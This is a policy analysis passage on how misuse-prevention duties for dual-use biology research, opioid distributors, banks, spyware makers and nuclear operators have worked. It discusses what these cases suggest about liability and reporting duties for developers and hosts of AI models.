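| Narrow lists | Horsepox was not a listed agent | Any pathogen can count, depending on what the research might do |
| Self-assessment | NIH decided whether its own grant needed outside review | Researchers still judge first, but the new body can audit those who answer "no" |
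| Funding as the only lever | A private company paid for the horsepox work | Little: other institutions are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the rules |
| Late review | The advisory board saw the bird flu papers after submission | Review comes before funding and continues during the work |
| No penalty | EcoHealth's late report had no serious consequence for years | Loss of funding and a ban of up to five years |

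The audits may be the most valuable change. The new body is allowed to check up to 25% of the researchers who say that their project raises no concern. Suppose 1,000 researchers say so and ten of them are wrong. If the body checks a random quarter and recognises every mistake, it has about a 94% chance of finding at least one. Over time, the audits could settle the argument about whether reviewers found so little because there was little to find, but the body is not required to carry them out.

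The penalty is a serious threat to anyone who depends on federal money. A laboratory that receives $1 million a year would lose $5 million under a five-year ban, so a one-in-four chance of getting caught makes a false answer worth avoiding. Grant recipients must also agree that obeying the policy is material to the government's decision to pay them. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from people who deceive it.

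These duties do not apply to a company that has never sought a grant. The U.S. Government acknowledges in its policy that ending all such research would require a new law. Universities with federal life-science funding must now report their privately funded work of this kind once a year, which is some improvement. NIH (2026) has proposed broader laboratory safety rules, but they too would apply only to institutions it supports.

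Other countries and international bodies haven't closed the gap either. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* (Zhang, 2026) compares six major instruments and finds that the World Health Organization's guidance is voluntary, the EU's dual-use regulation is binding but mostly concerns exports, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no means of verification.

### What worked, and what oversight costs

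Some duties did what they were meant to do. Anyone in the United States who possesses certain dangerous pathogens must register, pass security checks and allow inspections, regardless of who funds the research. The list is narrow, but the duty is clear and breaking it can be a crime. The journal editors who sent the bird flu papers for review had no legal duty to do so. Smith and Kamradt-Scott call the result a partial success because someone at least weighed the risks before publication.

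Scientists have also withheld information voluntarily. In 2013 a team that reported a new botulinum toxin left its genetic sequence out of the paper because no effective treatment existed. The researchers consulted several government agencies first, and the journal agreed to publish without the sequence. Voluntary restraint is most likely to succeed when researchers agree that there is a danger and can still publish most of their findings.

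No known biological attack has come from research that passed these reviews, but such attacks are so rare that their absence is only weak evidence that the reviews work.

Critics of the new policy think it will prevent too much good research. The American Society for Microbiology said the policy would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats", according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would prefer to spend money on safer laboratories and better training.

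The critics have a good argument in the projects already on hold. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, counts 40 projects on hold since 2025, about half of them related to tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it seems an unlikely source of the next pandemic. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter control of dangerous research, fears that the policy could be either too loose or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall goes further, saying the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

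Much of the trouble comes from abandoning lists altogether because the old ones were too narrow. A scientist could easily check whether a virus was one of the 15 listed. Now the scientist has to predict whether an experiment "could result in significant negative societal consequences", and may lose funding for five years after failing to recognise that it had become dangerous. A sensible scientist will therefore report anything doubtful. If researchers flagged just 2% of 50,000 projects, the single review body would have 1,000 cases, compared with the 10 that NIH once found, and a target of 90 days for each.

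A better arrangement might keep a list of clear cases that always need review, and add a general duty for unlisted work that the researcher recognises as dangerous. The list would give scientists certainty, and the general duty could cover future cases like the horsepox synthesis. Concealment would then carry the heaviest penalties, and honest mistakes would carry milder ones.

### Extending the framework to language models

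*Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) proposes treating research on language models as dual-use research of concern. It matches each of the advisory board's seven categories with a counterpart in AI. For example, making a pathogen more harmful corresponds to helping people with disinformation or cyberattacks, and widening the range of animals a pathogen can infect corresponds to lowering costs so that more people can misuse a model.

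The label would not prohibit the research. Grinbaum and Adomaitis recommend standard tests for deliberate abuse, independent testers who try to make the model cause harm, and publication of the results alongside the model. They also want hidden watermarks in AI-generated text, and norms for sharing responsibility among developers, users and others in the chain. They argue that a developer shouldn't be liable for everything its system might do, just as parents have only limited responsibility for their children.

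The proposal rightly gives work to several parties, calls for outside testing, and allows for the harm that too much restriction can do. It also draws attention to a danger that many AI researchers had treated as someone else's responsibility. Grinbaum and Adomaitis value the label partly for this political effect. Experience in biosecurity supports their view, since the bird flu dispute got officials to act on a proposal they had left unanswered for years.

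When applied to AI, the label "of concern" is far too broad for deciding which models need attention. The advisory board created it because nearly all biology could be misused somehow and the board needed a way to pick out the worst. But nearly every capable language model qualifies under the AI version, and one of its categories applies simply because society is coming to depend on such models. The model in the hypothetical bank fraud would be of concern, but so would almost all of its competitors, so the label wouldn't help a developer decide which one to hold back.

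Grinbaum and Adomaitis also acknowledge that the framework would lack "teeth", because biosecurity rules work mainly through government grants and private investors pay for most large AI models. The EU has since avoided this problem with its AI Act, which binds developers regardless of who funds them and lets the AI Office fine them. AI regulation is therefore already ahead of American biosecurity in covering privately funded work.

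Self-assessment would be harder to fix, because an AI company has even more reason than a university laboratory to decide that its product is safe. The most useful measure to copy would be the random audit, in which an outside body retests a sample of the models that developers judged harmless. Developers would also need to report which models they had cleared, so that the outside body could draw its sample.

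Grinbaum and Adomaitis leave the hardest part of their proposal, deciding who has which duties, for later. They say that somebody should create criteria for sharing responsibility, and point to the health department's 2017 framework as a model. In the EcoHealth case, several parties had a role under that framework, but NIH could still keep the project from the panel. An AI version would need to specify who must refer a case, to whom, and what happens if they don't.

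Late review may also do more damage in AI than in biology. Journal editors see a biology paper before the public does, and editors raised the alarm over bird flu, but an AI company can publish its own model whenever it likes. A person who downloads a model can start using it the same day, whereas someone who reads a dangerous biology paper still needs materials and laboratory skill. Chan and colleagues report that these remain substantial barriers even for people with AI assistance, although one 2026 study found that novices using language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those with only the internet.

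The American biosecurity rules issued in July 2026 don't prohibit purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will instead convene a group to monitor AI in biology. The ordinary rules apply if a scientist wants to make a pathogen that an AI system has designed.

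Controlling data is a narrower way to connect the two fields. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting new biological data into five levels according to how much it could help an AI model learn dangerous abilities. The vast majority of data would fall into the lowest level and have no restrictions. Approved researchers would work with especially sensitive data inside a secure computing system and could not remove it.

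This approach avoids several of the old mistakes because the categories are specific and the duty falls on people who control the data before anyone has trained a model on it. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that it might still cover the wrong data, because some models can predict how well a virus will spread from genetic sequences alone.

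## How have similar duties worked for medicines, finance and spyware?

Drug distributors, banks and spyware makers have all had duties to stop customers from misusing what they sell. But they also earn money from the suspicious customers they are supposed to turn away, and this has affected how well the duties have worked. Opioid distributors reported very few suspicious orders, and banks file more reports than the police can follow up. The best-known spyware maker argued that its customers were responsible for their own conduct. For nuclear power, the law instead names in advance one company that must pay for an accident, whoever caused it.

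### Opioid distributors

Under the Controlled Substances Act, every American manufacturer, distributor, pharmacy and doctor who handles prescription opioids must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Manufacturers and distributors may sell opioids only to others who have registered. Everyone registered must guard against diversion, the movement of legal drugs into illegal use.

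Drug distributors must run a system that spots suspicious orders and report those orders to the DEA, as the appeals judge Barbara Keenan explains in *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation* (2025). An order is suspicious if it is unusually large, unusually frequent or far from the pharmacy's normal pattern. According to a ruling from the West Virginia Judiciary (2022), a distributor must also hold such an order until it has investigated and found diversion unlikely.

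Manufacturers and distributors also had to report their shipments to a DEA database, which should have made breaches easy to detect. But the DEA had too few staff to scrutinise every company, so it relied heavily on the companies to police themselves.

Three drug distributors, AmerisourceBergen, Cardinal Health and McKesson, handle about 90% of the American market. Each set its own monthly limit for each pharmacy and reviewed orders that reached the limit. AmerisourceBergen's limit was three times the pharmacy's average monthly order over the previous four months. The DEA saw the distributors' systems and didn't object, but it never prescribed a formula.

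Such a limit rises with the orders it is supposed to restrain. Suppose a pharmacy has been buying 10,000 pills a month and the distributor recalculates the limit monthly. If the pharmacy always orders just under the limit, it can buy almost 30,000 pills in the first month, 45,000 in the second, 71,000 in the third and 117,000 in the fourth without triggering a review.

The companies also raised limits by hand. According to Keenan, they often did so when a pharmacy was about to reach its limit, and McKesson employees described the increases as "almost automatic". An AmerisourceBergen employee warned pharmacies that were close to their limits so that they could request increases and avoid having their orders reported. Even when orders exceeded the limit, the companies rarely reported them to the DEA. Between 2007 and 2011, AmerisourceBergen logged 775 such orders from one pharmacy in Cabell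 County, West Virginia, and reported 16 of them.

Cabell County and its largest city, Huntington, later sued all three distributors. The local governments say companies delivered 127 million painkillers to the county from 2006 to 2014, according to Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Distributors Must Face $2.5 Billion Suit After Ruling* (2025). Keenan puts the population of the two jurisdictions at nearly 150,000, so this was more than 90 pills a year for every resident.

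The distributors' one good excuse was that each generally saw only its own shipments. Three companies could each send a pharmacy a plausible number of pills and together send far too many. Congress addressed this in 2018 by giving manufacturers and distributors access to anonymised figures from the DEA's database. The change was sensible and inexpensive, but most of the harm had already been done.

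### Who answered for the opioids

For years, drug distributors had little to fear from the DEA. McKesson paid $13 million in 2008 and $150 million in 2017 to settle federal claims that it had failed to report suspicious orders. The 2017 payment was less than 0.1% of its annual revenue. The U.S. Department of Justice has accused AmerisourceBergen of giving so few resources to reviewing flagged orders that some reviews were "cursory, if not non-existent".

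Lawsuits by states, cities and counties cost the companies much more. The three distributors agreed to a national settlement worth up to $21 billion, without admitting wrongdoing (Carrier Management, 2025). In 2022, the pharmacy chains CVS, Walgreens and Walmart agreed to pay almost $14 billion. Companies were still settling claims in July 2026, when union health funds asked a judge to approve another $180 million from the same chains and three drug companies (Law360's *Union Funds Seek Final OK For $180M In Opioid Deals*).

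Huntington and Cabell County stayed out of the national settlement and went to trial. They argued that the distributors had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as public health. Judge David Faber ruled for the distributors in 2022. He thought their duty was only to avoid supplying pharmacies that were practically part of the illegal market. In October 2025, the appeals court held that the duty applies to every order and told him to reconsider.

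Faber reconsidered and reached the same result in November 2026. *Judge rules against Cabell-Huntington again in lawsuit against Big 3 opioid distributors* (Jenkins, 2026) quotes his finding that most doctors had prescribed in good faith by the medical standards of the time, and that this had driven the opioid volume. The distributors saw only bulk orders. *Cabell lawyers didn’t prove opioid flood was a ‘public nuisance,’ judge rules* (Beck, 2026) quotes his summary of the plaintiffs' theory, essentially that the volume itself was unreasonable.

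A company reported only 16 of 775 orders above its own limit, and good-faith prescribing doesn't explain that, though it may well explain most of the pills. So the distributors may have broken a clear duty without causing most of the epidemic. The retired teacher faces the same difficulty in her claim over the hypothetical bank fraud.

Three weeks later, Cardinal and McKesson agreed to pay the city and county $38 million, subject to final approval. The case against AmerisourceBergen continues. The plaintiffs' lawyer said Faber would award $320 million if the appeals court reversed him again (Jenkins, 2026, *Huntington-Cabell reach proposed settlement with 2 of Big 3 opioid distributors*).

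Courts elsewhere have disagreed too. Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021. Ohio's supreme court ruled in 2024 that state law barred such nuisance claims, which undid a $650 million award against three pharmacy chains. But in 2022 a federal judge in California found Walgreens liable for its part in San Francisco's opioid epidemic. The companies had the same duty to report in all of these states, but they had far less notice of what they would owe if they breached it.

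### Banks and dirty money

Banks must identify their customers, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones to the authorities. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 began this system in the United States. The Financial Action Task Force, an international body, has set similar standards for other countries since 1990. A bank that files a report must not tip off the customer, and American law protects it from being sued for making the report.

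Regulators detect breaches by inspecting banks' systems and testing whether alerts lead to proper investigations. They can punish a bank for weak controls even if nobody proves that a particular criminal got past them. This is an advantage over the opioid system, where companies could point out that the DEA had seen their controls and said nothing.

TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion after prosecutors found that three money laundering networks had moved more than $670 million through its accounts. One network had bribed bank employees with gift cards to help it. For six years, the bank's automatic monitoring had left out 92% of its transactions by value, partly because executives had refused to increase the compliance budget.

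Most banks react to penalties like that by reporting anything doubtful. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of them in 2018. They had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed 640,000 reports. At the typical bank, about 4% of reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. If that rate held for all 19 banks, roughly one alert in 600 led to follow-up.

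That may understate how useful the reports are, because investigators can search a database of old reports without telling the bank. In a 2020 survey by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, an estimated 72% of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used these reports in investigations over the previous few years.

The anti-money-laundering system seems to stop only a small share of criminal money. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009 and that the authorities seized less than 1% of it, probably around 0.2%, or about $3 billion. Europol found a somewhat higher rate in the European Union, where governments ultimately confiscated about 1.1% of estimated criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014.

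In *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), Ronald Pol calculated that anti-money laundering controls affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances, and that complying with them costs more than 100 times as much as the authorities recover.

Every number in that comparison is open to dispute. A widely quoted estimate that compliance cost $206 billion worldwide in 2023 comes from a survey by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software and gains if banks think others are spending heavily. That survey put the cost in the United States and Canada at $61 billion, while the 19 large banks in the earlier survey reported spending $2.4 billion. Thousands of smaller institutions and several years of growth explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. The Government Accountability Office looked at 11 American banks and found that compliance made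 up about 2% of operating expenses at the smallest and less than 1% at the largest.

The estimates of laundered money are even weaker, because criminals don't disclose their finances. Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday argued in 2018 that nobody could properly evaluate the system without better data. Seizures are also a poor measure of success. If a drug dealer keeps his cash in a garage because he is afraid to take it to a bank, the rules have made his life harder even though the authorities have recovered nothing. So Pol's ratio doesn't prove that the system fails, but the system's defenders have no good evidence that it is worth the cost.

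Anti-money-laundering rules also harm honest customers. Banks have closed the accounts of charities, money transfer firms and migrants because checking them properly cost more than they brought in. A bank loses little by refusing these customers, while one undetected launderer could cost it a great deal.

The government is generally responsible for penalizing banks that break these duties. The US Bank Secrecy Act gives victims of crime no right to sue, and fines normally go to the US Treasury. In Britain, a separate rule has required payment companies since October 2024 to reimburse most individuals whom a fraudster tricks into sending money within the country, up to £85,000, unless the customer was grossly careless. The sender's bank and the recipient's bank each pay half.

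If the retired teacher lived in Britain, she would probably get her money back under that rule without proving anything about an AI model. An equal split gives each bank less reason to take precautions than full liability would, as in the earlier example of the developer and the host. But the bank that held the fraudster's account had previously paid very little, so the rule gave it more reason to be careful.

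### Spyware and its customers

NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells Pegasus, a program that can secretly take over a phone. Israel's defence ministry must license each export, and the government agencies that buy Pegasus promise to use it only against serious crime and terrorism. NSO says it sells "only to vetted intelligence and law enforcement agencies", according to The Record.

Neither the licensing nor the promises gave outsiders a way to find out about abuse, which customers had reason to hide and the seller had reason not to look for. The ministry had interests besides preventing misuse, since a licence to buy Pegasus could win Israel diplomatic favours. NSO said in 2021 that it had disconnected five customers after investigating misuse, so it could find some abuse when it tried. That November, the United States put the company on a trade blacklist, and Israel reportedly cut the list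 of countries eligible for such exports from 102 to 37, which it could presumably have done earlier.

WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, detected the best-known abuse in 2019, when it found that someone had used its system to send Pegasus to about 1,400 phones and other devices. The targets included human rights leaders, journalists and diplomats, according to MediaPost's *Spyware Company NSO Unlawfully Hacked WhatsApp, Judge Rules*. WhatsApp sued NSO in California.

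NSO argued that its customers were responsible. Its spokesman said the system was "operated solely by our clients" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre), and the company has maintained that it doesn't know whom they target. It also claimed immunity from lawsuits because it acted for foreign governments. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press explains that this would have given spyware firms almost complete protection from lawsuits in American courts. An appeals court rejected the claim, and the Supreme Court declined to hear NSO's appeal.

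Sworn testimony then weakened the rest of the defence. A former employee of an American affiliate said that customers only had to enter a phone number and "press Install", and WhatsApp's lawyers called the customers' role "minimal" (The Record). Vice had earlier reported, citing people familiar with the work and a contract with Ghana, that NSO staff took part in essentially every step except launching the attack. The customers still chose the targets, which is more than a minimal contribution to spying on a journalist. But NSO was much more directly involved in the harm than the company in the bank fraud, which published a model and never dealt with the criminal.

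In December 2024, the court found NSO liable for breaking federal and California hacking laws and WhatsApp's terms of service. Davis Polk, the law firm that represented WhatsApp, says this was the first time an American court had held a commercial spyware company liable. NSO was liable because Pegasus broke into WhatsApp's system, so the court didn't need to decide whether NSO was responsible for whom its customers targeted. NSO would presumably have been liable even if every target had been a serious criminal.

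Export control also hindered the investigation. In *WhatsApp Inc. v. NSO Group Technologies Limited* (2024), Judge Phyllis Hamilton of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California writes that NSO made some of the Pegasus code available only to Israeli citizens in Israel. NSO suggested that WhatsApp could ask the Israeli government for an export licence if it wanted to use the code in America. Hamilton called this impracticable and penalised NSO for repeatedly disobeying orders to hand over evidence.

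### What the WhatsApp case cost NSO

In May 2025, a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and about $167 million in punitive damages. In October, Judge Hamilton cut the punitive damages to $4 million (CyberScoop, *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*). The reduced sum is nine times the compensation, about the most that the Supreme Court's rule normally allows. The final judgment was $4,447,190 (Mealey's, *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit*, 2025), or about $3,200 for each device.

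The owners of those devices got none of it. Some people who said NSO's customers had spied on them sued the company themselves, but American judges dismissed several of their cases because the claimants or the events were foreign. In 2025 an appeals court revived one of those cases, brought by journalists in El Salvador. WhatsApp could sue more easily because it was an American company with servers in California.

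NSO feared Hamilton's injunction more than the damages. The injunction permanently bars the company from targeting WhatsApp, and NSO told the court that this could "force NSO out of business" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). But enforcing it requires someone to prove a breach. In June 2026, Meta asked the court to hold NSO in contempt over new attempts to trick WhatsApp users into clicking malicious links, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026).

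Hamilton refused in October to hold NSO in contempt. Smalley (2026) reports in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* that WhatsApp relied on one security engineer, who had linked 23 accounts to NSO. WhatsApp wouldn't explain in detail how he had linked them because spyware firms could use the information to avoid detection. Hamilton said that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" in withholding the evidence. Apple had dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason.

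The ruling seems fair to NSO, since a court shouldn't punish a company on evidence the company can't test, but it leaves the injunction hard to enforce. A judge could examine such evidence privately or have a neutral expert do so. An AI company that detects misuse by secret methods may need the same arrangement. NSO has also appealed against the original liability ruling, the injunction and the damages, and the two sides were still filing arguments in mid-2026 (Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026)).

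### Nuclear power: one company pays

The law on nuclear accidents avoids most of these arguments by channelling liability to the operator of the plant. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, victims can hold only the operator liable. The operator must pay even if nobody proves that it was careless, and it must carry insurance or other financial cover. The conventions excuse it for damage from war or insurrection but not from terrorism, so it is liable even for some deliberate attacks by strangers.

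Channelling settles in advance who is liable, so someone who lives near a damaged reactor doesn't have to find out whether the operator, the designer of a valve or a saboteur was at fault. Suppliers also wanted this arrangement. In the 1950s, American manufacturers were unwilling to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them.

The United States gets a similar result through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Victims can in principle sue a supplier, but the operator's coverage pays the claim. Each plant carries $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion.

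This shared bill gives operators a reason to watch one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators set up an institute that sends experts to inspect members' plants. Joseph Rees's 1994 book about the institute is called *Hostages of Each Other*. The proposal to make leading AI companies jointly liable for catastrophes relies on the same incentive.

One of channelling's two main drawbacks is a cap on what victims can recover. Under the current version of the Paris Convention, a country may limit an operator's liability to €700 million, and public money covers some of the loss above that. In the United States, Congress would have to decide what to do once the $16 billion available for compensation ran out. A cap subsidises the operator, because the operator doesn't pay in full for the worst accidents it might cause.

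Public money can still be needed when liability has no cap. Japan makes nuclear operators liable without limit, but it required only ¥120 billion of cover per plant when the Fukushima reactors melted down in 2011. Compensation has since passed ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times as much. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power, couldn't have paid, so the government lent it the money and is recovering it over decades from the company and other utilities.

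Suppliers also have less reason to be careful. About 3,800 people sued General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi over the Fukushima reactors, and a Tokyo court dismissed the case in 2016 because only the operator could be liable. Operators can partly make up for this by demanding quality in their contracts, and regulators check designs before construction. India tried to give suppliers more reason to be careful with a 2010 law that let operators recover money from suppliers of defective equipment. Foreign suppliers largely stayed away, and India abandoned the approach in 2025.

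### Which features worked better

| System | Who could spot a breach | What a company risked by ignoring one | Who received the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opioids | The DEA, from shipment data | Small fines, then billions in lawsuits years later | Mostly states and local governments |
| Banking | Inspectors with access to the bank's systems | Fines of up to billions | The government |
| Spyware | Outsiders such as WhatsApp | Blacklisting, a small judgment and an injunction | WhatsApp |
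| Nuclear power | Safety inspectors and other operators | Liability whether or not it was careless | Victims |

The opioid and banking results probably differ because the companies had different incentives. Distributors lost a sale when they blocked a legitimate order but for years risked little by shipping suspicious ones, so they reported almost nothing. Banks can lose billions if they miss a launderer but waste only some staff time on a useless report, so they report far too much. A duty to report works better when a company has something to lose from both over-reporting and under-reporting. Regulators could achieve this by checking a sample of reports and of unreported cases, and penalising companies for poor judgment in either direction.

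It also helps if someone other than the company sets the standard. The distributors chose their own limits and then raised them. If a regulator had published a single formula, it might have been a bad one, but AmerisourceBergen couldn't have changed it to spare a customer an investigation.

Access to evidence helps only if authorities act on it. The DEA had the best data of any authority in these cases but failed to act in time. Bank inspectors did better because they examined how banks' controls worked, though they took six years to deal with TD Bank's. Only nuclear law and the British reimbursement rule reliably compensate the people harmed. They do so regardless of who was at fault, so they need separate safety rules to prevent the harm.

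### How AI differs

The opioid rules depended on repeat orders. Pharmacies had to restock the pills they sold, so a distributor that became suspicious of one in 2008 could still refuse its next order. But the criminal in the bank fraud needed to download only one file to write to 400,000 people, so a host that became suspicious a week later could not have stopped him by refusing further downloads.

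A downloadable AI model also has no shipments to count. Sending 127 million pills to one county is a warning in itself, but 3 million downloads of a model in a month don't show what anyone is doing with it. People can copy the file from one another without leaving a record.

A hosted model is much more like a bank account. Customers keep coming back, and the company can check who they are and close their accounts. It also sees more than a bank does because it can read their requests, although constant reading would intrude on their privacy. Duties to know customers and report suspicions could therefore work for hosted models, and cloud companies could check the identities of people who rent computers to run their own models. These duties would probably produce the same flood of reports if regulators punished only the cases a company missed.

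Suspicious use is harder to define for general-purpose AI models than for drugs such as oxycodone. An unusually large order of oxycodone is grounds for suspicion because the drug has few uses. But a customer who asks a model for thousands of personalized letters about overdue payments may be a fraudster, a debt collector or a bank.

Channelling would face a different obstacle, because AI models are harder to trace and control than reactors. The authorities know where a reactor is and who runs it, and can refuse to let it start without insurance. But a fraudulent letter doesn't show which model wrote it, and a small developer can publish weights without asking anyone. Channelling might suit the few companies that run the most capable models on their own servers, if it covered only very large harms that investigators could trace to a model. It would also give hosts and adapters less reason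 to take care, so they would still need duties of their own.

Some misuse of AI eventually passes through a business that can count orders or payments. A person who wants to make a dangerous virus may have to order DNA from a supplier that screens orders. The criminal in the bank fraud had to receive $30 million from 6,000 people. If he spread it evenly over 60 accounts, each received 100 payments from strangers within three months, averaging $5,000, a pattern banks already have a duty to look for.
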